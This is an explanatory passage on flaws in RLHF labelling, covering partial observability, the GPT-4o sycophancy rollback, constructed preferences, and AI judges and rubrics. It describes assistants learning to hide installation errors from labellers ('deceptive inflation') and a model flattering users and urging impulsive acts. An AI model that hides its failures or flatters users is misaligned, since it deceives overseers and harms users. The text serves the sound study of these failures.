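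The human experiment used videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks, and the team kept 46 per group. People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the one that saw no video beforehand.

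A crash video might also make people more cautious about driving in general. But when Dandekar and colleagues asked participants what skills the car still needed, GPT-4 rated the comments of those who had seen the crashes as showing less confidence in the car. So the videos did change beliefs about the car, but those beliefs may not be what changed the choices. The analysis also used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

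If chatbot labellers behave similarly, someone who expects a model to invent references might try to discourage this by rejecting an answer even when its references are all correct. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers representative samples of the current model's behaviour, and warn that a developer could steer the labels by showing only selected samples.

### Faults the labeller cannot see

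Labellers can also be wrong about what the assistant did. When an assistant installs software or searches the web, much of its work happens out of their sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a labeller who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares options by their expected value under that belief.

Here is a simplified version of their main example. An assistant tries to install a program, and half of all attempts fail. Success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error message −2, and a failure with the message hidden −5, because the user discovers it later. Not trying is worth 0. An assistant that shows its errors is therefore worth $0.5 \cdot 6 - 0.5 \cdot 2 = 2$, and one that hides them is worth $0.5 \cdot 6 - 0.5 \cdot 5 = 0.5$. But the labeller sees an empty log both after a hidden failure and when the assistant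 didn't try. If the labeller thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of being a hidden failure, they value it at −1, and so value the assistant that hides its errors at $0.5 \cdot 6 - 0.5 \cdot 1 = 2.5$. Training on these labels teaches the assistant to hide its errors. The labeller would prefer the assistant that shows them only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 40%.

Lang and colleagues prove that mistakes of this kind take one of two forms. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true value and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the average value it appears to have. Suppose training finds the policy $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ that looks best, and the truly best policy $\pi^*$ looks worse. Then

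$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi_{\text{obs}}) > J_{\text{obs}}(\pi^*) \quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_{\text{obs}}) < J(\pi^*),$$

so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ is larger for $\pi_{\text{obs}}$. That difference equals the labeller's average overestimate minus their average underestimate. Compared with $\pi^*$, the trained policy must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first *deceptive inflation*, as when the assistant hides errors. They call the second *overjustification*, where the policy sacrifices real value to make its good work visible. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, a suspicious labeller may reward an assistant for printing pages of detail that the user would rather not read.

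Collecting more labels from people who see the same log would not correct the mistake. A developer who knew what labellers believe could account for those beliefs when fitting rewards. In four simulated cases where standard training chose the wrong action, this correction found the right one three times, once by luck. It can fail because labels may lack the necessary information. If two outcomes always look the same to a labeller, the developer can learn from the labels only the average value the labeller places on them. Lang and colleagues also suggest fully inspecting some cases, or letting labellers question the model about what it did, though nobody yet knows how to ensure that it answers truthfully.

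### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written guidelines, and whether users like them. The model's behaviour depends on which signals are used and how they are weighted.

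The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

A modest increase in the weight on user approval can make flattery more likely than honesty. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the primary signal and 1 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 1 and 3. If the total reward gives approval a weight of $w$ and the primary signal a weight of $1 - w$, the honest answer's total is $2 - w$ and the flattering one's is $1 + 2w$, so the order reverses at $w = \tfrac13$. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and the KL coefficient is 0.1, raising $w$ from 0.2 to 0.4 changes the trained policy's odds from 55 to 1 in favour of the honest answer to 7 to 1 in favour of the flattering one.

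This calculation holds even if the approval signal is accurate, so the problem differs from over-optimisation of a faulty estimate. People may really have liked the flattering answers. If so, the mistake is in the weight that sets how much correctness the developer will give up for a given gain in approval, and labellers don't choose that weight.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on a small number of users, and the results, including thumbs-up rates, looked good. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off", but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the user results. It now calls that the wrong decision and says such concerns can block a release even when the test results look good.

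This account comes from OpenAI, which calls its diagnosis an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including some to memory and to how recent the data were. OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the approval signal, so it is uncertain how much that signal contributed to the problem.

### One reply at a time

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Standard training also has a short horizon, because a labeller compares two replies at one point in a conversation and training treats the chosen reply as if the task ended there. In reinforcement learning, a *discount factor* between 0 and 1 sets the weight of rewards that arrive one step later, and standard training in effect sets it to 0.

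Suppose a user writes "fix my essay" without saying what is wrong with it. Rewriting it immediately is worth 0.6. Asking what the user dislikes is worth nothing in itself but leads to a rewrite worth 1. If scores reflect only the immediate value of each reply, a model that always picks the top-scoring reply will rewrite the essay without asking.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that this problem disappears if labellers judge by regret. Asking then has a regret of 0 and rewriting at once has a regret of 0.4. Choosing the best-scoring reply at each turn is therefore the right plan for the whole conversation, because the labeller has already looked ahead. This may help to explain why one-reply training works so well. However, the evidence that people judge by regret comes from a task involving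 delivery vans, and a labeller who looks ahead must also guess how well the model will use the user's reply.

Effects beyond the conversation are harder to judge. No labeller can tell from one reply whether a user will come to rely on the chatbot for every decision. OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which partly addresses this. But over a longer period, a chatbot can also raise satisfaction by changing what the user wants. Tan and colleagues argue that a system which maximises its total reward over many requests has an incentive to steer people towards requests that are easier to satisfy. *Constructive Alignment* makes the related point that one can't tell from expressed satisfaction whether a system respects people's agency or shapes their desires.

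Scoring one reply at a time at least gives the model no direct reward for influencing what the user asks next.

### Preferences made by the question

Psychologists have long doubted that people always have settled preferences, as this section has so far assumed labellers do. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. No single utility function fits both answers. Slovic later concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends this idea to conversations with AI systems, where the system can help form the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. For RLHF, the betting result also means that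 labellers could rank two answers differently when asked what an improvement is worth than when asked to choose between them.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of this in two datasets where people rated material from 0 to 100. In one, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the other, where people rated how harmful prompts were, someone gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, the same person's two ratings differed by at most 15 points in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%.

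Random inconsistency would average out over many labellers, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistency in their data does not, because the less consistent people rated prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing these people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because someone who rates everything at 100 never contradicts themselves, so a strict rater can appear consistent without judging more carefully. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore remove lenient values along with careless ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. They also studied ratings, which people tend to give less consistently than comparisons.

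In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to choose the better of two chatbot answers and then explain their choice. On four trials per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice. People failed to object on 91% of these trials. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, for being specific and accurate.

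The experiment shows that people hold such preferences loosely and that the reasons they write down are poor evidence of why they chose, which matters for developers who collect written reasons alongside labels. It doesn't show that the choices themselves were arbitrary, because the swap came after the choice. Some explanations even matched the answer that the person had originally chosen.

Defenders of preference data can reasonably reply that if a labeller prefers an answer in 75% of the contexts in which someone might ask, the labeller has a weak preference of a definite size. A random utility model can represent such a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for preferences that people construct from relevant considerations, and they also accept that labellers probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. The reply is weaker when all labellers see the same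 screen and wording, because any influence these have then pushes all the labels in the same direction.

### Preferences or standards

Even stable, well-measured preferences might be the wrong thing to aim for. Tan and colleagues argue that people form preferences from values such as honesty, health and beauty, and that a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Knowing that someone prefers one answer to another therefore helps little in a new case where those reasons apply differently.

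They also argue that some preferences are incomplete. Someone may be unable to rank a life in a democracy with a serious risk of poverty against a secure life without political freedom. A small pay rise would break a tie between equally good options, but it might not settle this choice. In a comparison, the labeller still has to choose one. If the choices split evenly, the Bradley–Terry model gives both options the same score, and a slight improvement to either would then give it the higher score.

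Preferences also change. People adapt their preferences to what is available, even in oppressive circumstances, and come to want new things through reflection or habit. A developer who wants to satisfy a user's preferences has to decide whether the present or later ones count, and can't decide that by consulting the preferences alone.

Tan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. A general-purpose chatbot should be a good assistant, one that respects users' values, admits when a choice is hard, and refuses to help them harm others. They add that RLHF already works somewhat like this. A labeller who says which answer is more helpful or truthful is judging the answers by a standard, and may have no personal stake in them. The labels are evidence about what the standard requires, so RLHF needs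 to be described differently more than it needs a new algorithm.

How a developer should treat the data depends on what labellers are judging. Judgements about truthfulness can be mistaken, unlike tastes, so it makes sense to give experts more weight. For judgements about harm, Tan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the people most exposed to it. If most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, that doesn't show that the chatbot should reproduce them.

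The proposal has some of the problems it was meant to solve. People disagree about standards as well as tastes, and a question's wording can influence judgements of helpfulness just as it influences preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeller, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal the difference. Preferences also offer some protection against paternalism, since a user who wants a blunt answer has a claim to it even if someone else thinks an ideal assistant would be gentle. Tan and colleagues themselves accept scalar rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people readily trade cost against comfort.

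### Instructions, AI judges and rubrics

If labellers apply a standard, whoever writes it makes part of the value judgement. The InstructGPT labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness in the training data because OpenAI told them to. Training labellers can also change which features of an option they respond to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught one group of ten people to judge delivery routes by partial return and another to judge them by regret. Each group's choices moved significantly towards the model it had learned. When people moved to a new game, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret did not, perhaps because regret is tiring to compute. Changing only the wording of the question had a significant effect in some settings.

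Instructions still leave room for interpretation, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work showing that labellers interpret them differently. A developer can leave less room for interpretation by replacing the labellers with a language model. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares two answers using a written principle, and its judgments replace human labels about harm. A few pages of principles can then determine a very large number of labels. Where a principle is vague, the model's judgment depends on its earlier training, so the people who wrote or labelled that training data still influence the result without knowing it.

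AI judges have weaknesses of their own. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. Some accepted it much more often when their earlier reasoning was missing from the conversation, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 52%. When explicitly pressed to change their minds, the models typically did so about 91% of the time. A judge might face such pressure if it discusses its verdict with another model, but not if it gives a single verdict and hears no reply.

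A *rubric* divides the standard into separate criteria. A judge checks each one, and the reward is a weighted sum,

$$r(y) = \sum_k w_k\,c_k(y),$$

where $c_k(y)$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not. Suppose one explanation of the Moon landing is accurate but uses words a six-year-old won't know, and another is simple but gets the year wrong. With a weight of 3 for accuracy and 2 for simplicity, the first wins. Swapping the weights makes the second win, although the judge has found exactly the same facts. When labellers compare whole answers, this trade-off emerges from their choices. With a rubric, its author fixes the trade-off in advance.

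Outsiders can read an explicit weight and object to it, but a rubric gives no weight to anything its author forgot. A labeller who reads a condescending explanation can mark it down even if the instructions never mention condescension, whereas a judge that checks only for accuracy and simplicity will give it full marks. Adding up the weighted scores also lets strengths make up for any fault, so a medical answer could earn most of its points for clarity while recommending a lethal dose. To rule that out, the rubric's author has to add a veto.

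OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a mixture of these approaches. Its written guidelines, the Model Spec, explicitly discourage sycophancy, and the company considered compliance with them, among other things, when choosing reward signals. The update was still sycophantic, because the guidelines influence training only through the signals that measure compliance and the weights on those signals. Tan and colleagues point to collective constitutional AI, in which members of the public help write the principles, as one way to share authorship. This still requires a rule for combining their views.
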